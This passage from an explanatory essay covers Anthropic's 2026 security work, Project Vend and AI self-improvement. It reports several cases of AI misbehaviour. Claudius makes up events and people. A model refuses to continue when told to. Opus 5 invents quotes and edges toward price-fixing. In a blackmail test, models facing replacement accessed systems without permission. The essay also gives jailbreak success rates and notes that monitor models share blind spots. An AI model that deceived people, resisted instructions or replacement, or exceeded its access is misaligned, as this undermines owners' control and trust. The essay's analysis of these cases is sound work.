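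Some of the reports may also be wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, so part of the backlog may be false alarms. But there is also a real backlog. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, and Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of them. In May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design repairs. Companies fixing their own code move faster. Customers of Anthropic's security product repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. This suggests that open-source projects are short of people to make repairs, and giving more companies access to Mythos would do little to change that.

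Outsiders have struggled to check Anthropic's progress. Schneier found the low number of repairs "fishy" and objected that the company withheld details and asked for trust. In June, the security company VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories while its public ledger showed only 27 fixed flaws. Almost five months into the project, Garrity (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had just updated the ledger for the first time. Publishing details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding. Once it releases the details, anyone can use the fingerprint to check that they match what it originally recorded, but until then the public cannot tell whether the findings were important.

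### How long the head start lasted

Restricting access also means that Anthropic chooses whom to protect first. Z.ai raised this objection when it announced its GLM-5.3 model in August, Baptista and Chen reported. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that control should not be left to a few users of closed models. Z.ai was promoting a competing product, but the point is fair. A large software company can use Mythos to protect its products and reputation, while a smaller competitor must use a weaker model. Anthropic's searches of open-source code spread some of the benefit, and repairs to widely used products protect their users, but neither helps an organisation whose own custom software has many vulnerabilities.

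The arrival of comparable models further weakens the case for restriction. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He took the agencies to believe that nobody could confine these abilities to well-meaning users any longer. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead the testing of models' hacking abilities at Meta, argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals could now run teams of hacking agents on their own computers.

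Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 capable enough to delay releasing its weights by two weeks. If Anthropic's head start for defenders ended when attackers could download a comparable model, it lasted less than five months. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reported that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Graham's team, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

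There is little public evidence of harm so far. By early October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3, according to Blanco. Saxe, interviewed by ChinaTalk, thought AI had so far favoured defenders. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time in which to discover espionage. Anthropic found the Chinese campaign of 2025 because the spies were using its service. No AI company can watch attackers who run a downloaded model on their own machines, which is the situation Graham had warned Congress about.

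The five months were still useful, because every flaw fixed in that time was one that GLM-5.3 could otherwise have helped someone exploit. But they were too short for open-source software, where most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix in November. Restricting Mythos for longer would not have extended the five months, because Anthropic did not control when Z.ai released its model.

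### Anthropic and the US government in 2026

While Graham was praising the Treasury, Anthropic was in conflict with other parts of the government. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep suspect products out of military systems. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The label reflected a disagreement about who decides how the military uses Claude, not a finding by government testers that the model was insecure.

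In June the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It allowed them back on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. Six months before the withdrawal, Graham had asked Congress for export controls on chips and for government testing that would help Anthropic release models faster.

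In July, shortly after this episode, Graham called for industry-wide testing standards. He told Fox Business that companies should work out with the government what the tests should be, publish the results, and know that a model is safe before releasing it. He did not say who would decide that a model had failed, or what would happen to it then. Those are the hardest questions, but with even a basic published standard, companies would know in advance what could keep a model off the market.

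The US government has since moved some way towards outside checks. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will hire their own auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

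## Models acting on their own: Project Vend and the pace of AI progress

The spies who used Claude in 2025 had it do most of their work, but people still chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps. Graham also worries about models that people mostly leave alone. He told 60 Minutes that an owner might be glad to have a model build a billion-dollar business, but not to discover one morning that the model had locked the owner out of it (CBS News, *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*). To build the business, a model would probably need access to its accounts and passwords, and it could use that access to lock the owner out.

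Graham's answer is to start measuring autonomy now and to "run as many weird experiments as possible and see what happens". Ordinary evaluations mostly find what their designers thought to look for. A hacking test has a defined goal, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might go wrong while running a company for a month. Anthropic has also tested how much Claude helped its staff work with a robot dog, but the team's best-known unusual experiment is the Project Vend shop.

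### The office shop

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models for safety. The researchers called the model Claudius and told it to make a profit without going bankrupt. Claudius could search the web, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long to process at once.

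Claudius had a lot of human help. Andon's staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler. Its email tool could not send real emails. People also reviewed its purchases and stepped in when it got stuck, CBS News reported.

Even so, Claudius lost money, which Anthropic showed in a chart without stating a total. The steepest drop came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and then priced them below what it had paid. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

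Phase two ran for some months of 2025, though Anthropic kept changing the set-up and did not clearly separate the phases. In its December report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), the company wrote that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, but it again gave no total. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, had branches in New York and London, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times before it answered a request.

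Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions at the same time, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from a better model, which a team watching for dangerous progress would most like to know.

### Discounts, a blazer and the FBI

One Anthropic employee got $200 out of Claudius by saying that it had already promised a discount, Graham told 60 Minutes. Another pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too quick to grant requests. But Claudius did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

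The blazer episode began without any obvious trick on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another supplier and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After staff objected that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Graham told 60 Minutes that the team was trying to work out where the blazer came from, but "we just genuinely don't know".

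The FBI complaint came from a simulation run before the shop opened. After ten days without sales, the model decided to close the business, then noticed that its account was still being charged a $2 fee. It drafted an urgent email to the FBI's cyber division reporting a financial crime. When the people running the simulation told it to continue, it refused and declared the business dead. The email was never sent. Graham saw "a sense of moral responsibility" in this, which seems generous, since the model had mistaken a small fee for a crime and then stopped taking instructions. Of the episodes, this one comes closest to an owner losing control of a company.

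### An AI boss and the shops of 2026

CBS News presented an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, as the solution to the scams. Seymour set sales targets and negotiated prices with Claudius. According to Anthropic's less favorable December report, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. On some nights the two models exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have made money despite Seymour's management.

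Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. AI developers who use models to monitor other models could run into the same problem, because a monitor that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss many of them.

Models have since become much better at running a simulated shop. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average, Futurism reported. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, more than five times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

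The newer models can also be ruthless. In July, Andon had Opus 5 compete with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when it bargained with suppliers. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and gave customers $8.54 in refunds over six rounds. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could break US competition law, but later moved towards fixing prices anyway.

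Claudius had also come close to breaking the law, by preparing to agree to a type of onion contract that a 1958 statute bans. But neither it nor Seymour had noticed the problem, and Seymour cancelled the plan once someone told them. A model that knows the law and looks for a way around it is harder to correct. Opus 5 knew that its competitors were AI models and may have treated the contest as a game, so the result doesn't show that it would cheat real customers. Still, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. Anthropic's usual tests may miss how a model behaves when its only goal is profit.

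Running a real shop has proved harder. Andon gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease in San Francisco and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. In August Luna, which had forgotten the policy it wrote, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). By September the shop was losing money fast and had no customers when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The staff were content, though, Schäfer wrote in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

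### What a shop can show about national security

One playful experiment can show that a failure is possible, even one nobody had thought to test for. The most useful example may be a vote on the chief executive's name. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius believed it. It ended up announcing that a member of staff called Mihir was the shop's actual chief executive, and the organisers had to take back control. Claude had accepted a similar false story about who was asking and why when the Chinese spies persuaded it that their attacks were legitimate security tests.

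The shop's results can't be used to estimate how often such failures would happen elsewhere. Its customers were mostly Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking it, and Anthropic admits that the shop later did better partly because they got tired of pushing for discounts. According to Slashdot, when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try the machine, they talked it into giving away its entire stock and it went bankrupt.

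Running a shop badly is also no evidence that a model is safe. Claude Mythos could complete a simulated attack on a company network in the same year that Luna ordered too much stock. A consistently profitable AI business would be more worrying. Anthropic pointed out that criminals could use one to finance their activities, and a more capable AI might have its own reasons to gather money without human oversight.

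### From the blackmail test to real companies

In July 2026 Fox Business asked Graham about an experiment from the previous year, in which researchers threatened to uninstall and replace AI agents from several companies. According to the channel, every model accessed emails or other systems without permission in order to blackmail or threaten the user. Graham called the study a good indicator of abilities that were "just now becoming real". He said that as companies deploy more capable models more widely, threats that first appear in research might appear in the real world. He added that models already did "weird things sometimes in deployments in real companies", but did not name any. Because the blackmail test was staged, it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this at work.

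A week later, Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three outside organisations that had occurred during its hacking tests. The break-ins support Graham's general point but not the particular fear that the blackmail test raises, because Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. In October, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company published examples of unintended actions Claude had taken, both in tests and in the company's internal use.

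### Self-improvement and the "country of geniuses"

Graham told Fox Business that AI abilities were growing rapidly, perhaps faster than before, and that developers needed more testing and safeguards at such a time. His team studies whether models will try to improve themselves faster than people can follow. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company is "not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable, but that AI is already speeding up its work. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes the worry as a feedback loop in which models speed up coding and research, leading to better models that speed up the work again. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark predicted that by the end of 2028 an AI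 system would more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself completely on its own.

In written testimony to Congress in December 2025, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham gave Anthropic's view that "a country of geniuses in a data center" may be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. The phrase comes from Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where it means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work by itself for days or weeks.

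Clark told Goldman that the prediction came directly from the new kinds of tests that Graham's team runs, such as long, multi-step hacking tasks. Scores on these unpublished tests kept rising. This is good evidence that progress has not plateaued, but it only weakly supports a particular date, since progress at hacking does not show when a model will match the best biologists.

Anthropic has published some evidence on the first step of the feedback loop. It is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and its data suggested in June 2026 that frontier models had sped up coding, debugging and research, Axios reported. Speeding up these tasks is well short of a model designing its own successor. The data also do not show how much sooner better models will arrive, since people may still have to choose what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

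Progress also shows in the simulated shop, where Claude's average final balance rose by nearly 40% between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5, released in July. But Opus 5 ended far below what Andon expects of a skilled person, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a country of geniuses.

Sceptics who expected AI progress to slow have been wrong so far. Goldman's 2025 article quoted Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta's AI research lab, as calling models "dumber than a cat". That description was a poor guide to what they could soon do. Anthropic has since reported that Claude, working largely on its own, improved on the best published designs for quantum circuits, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

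The narrower doubt that models can reliably do long, messy jobs, such as running a real shop, has held up better. As of early December 2026, the word "geniuses" seems fair for some technical fields, but Anthropic's forecast would need a rapid change in the next few months to come true across most of them. Luna's losses are little reassurance about self-improvement, because much of AI research is coding and experiments with measurable results, and Anthropic's data suggest that models already speed up that kind of work.
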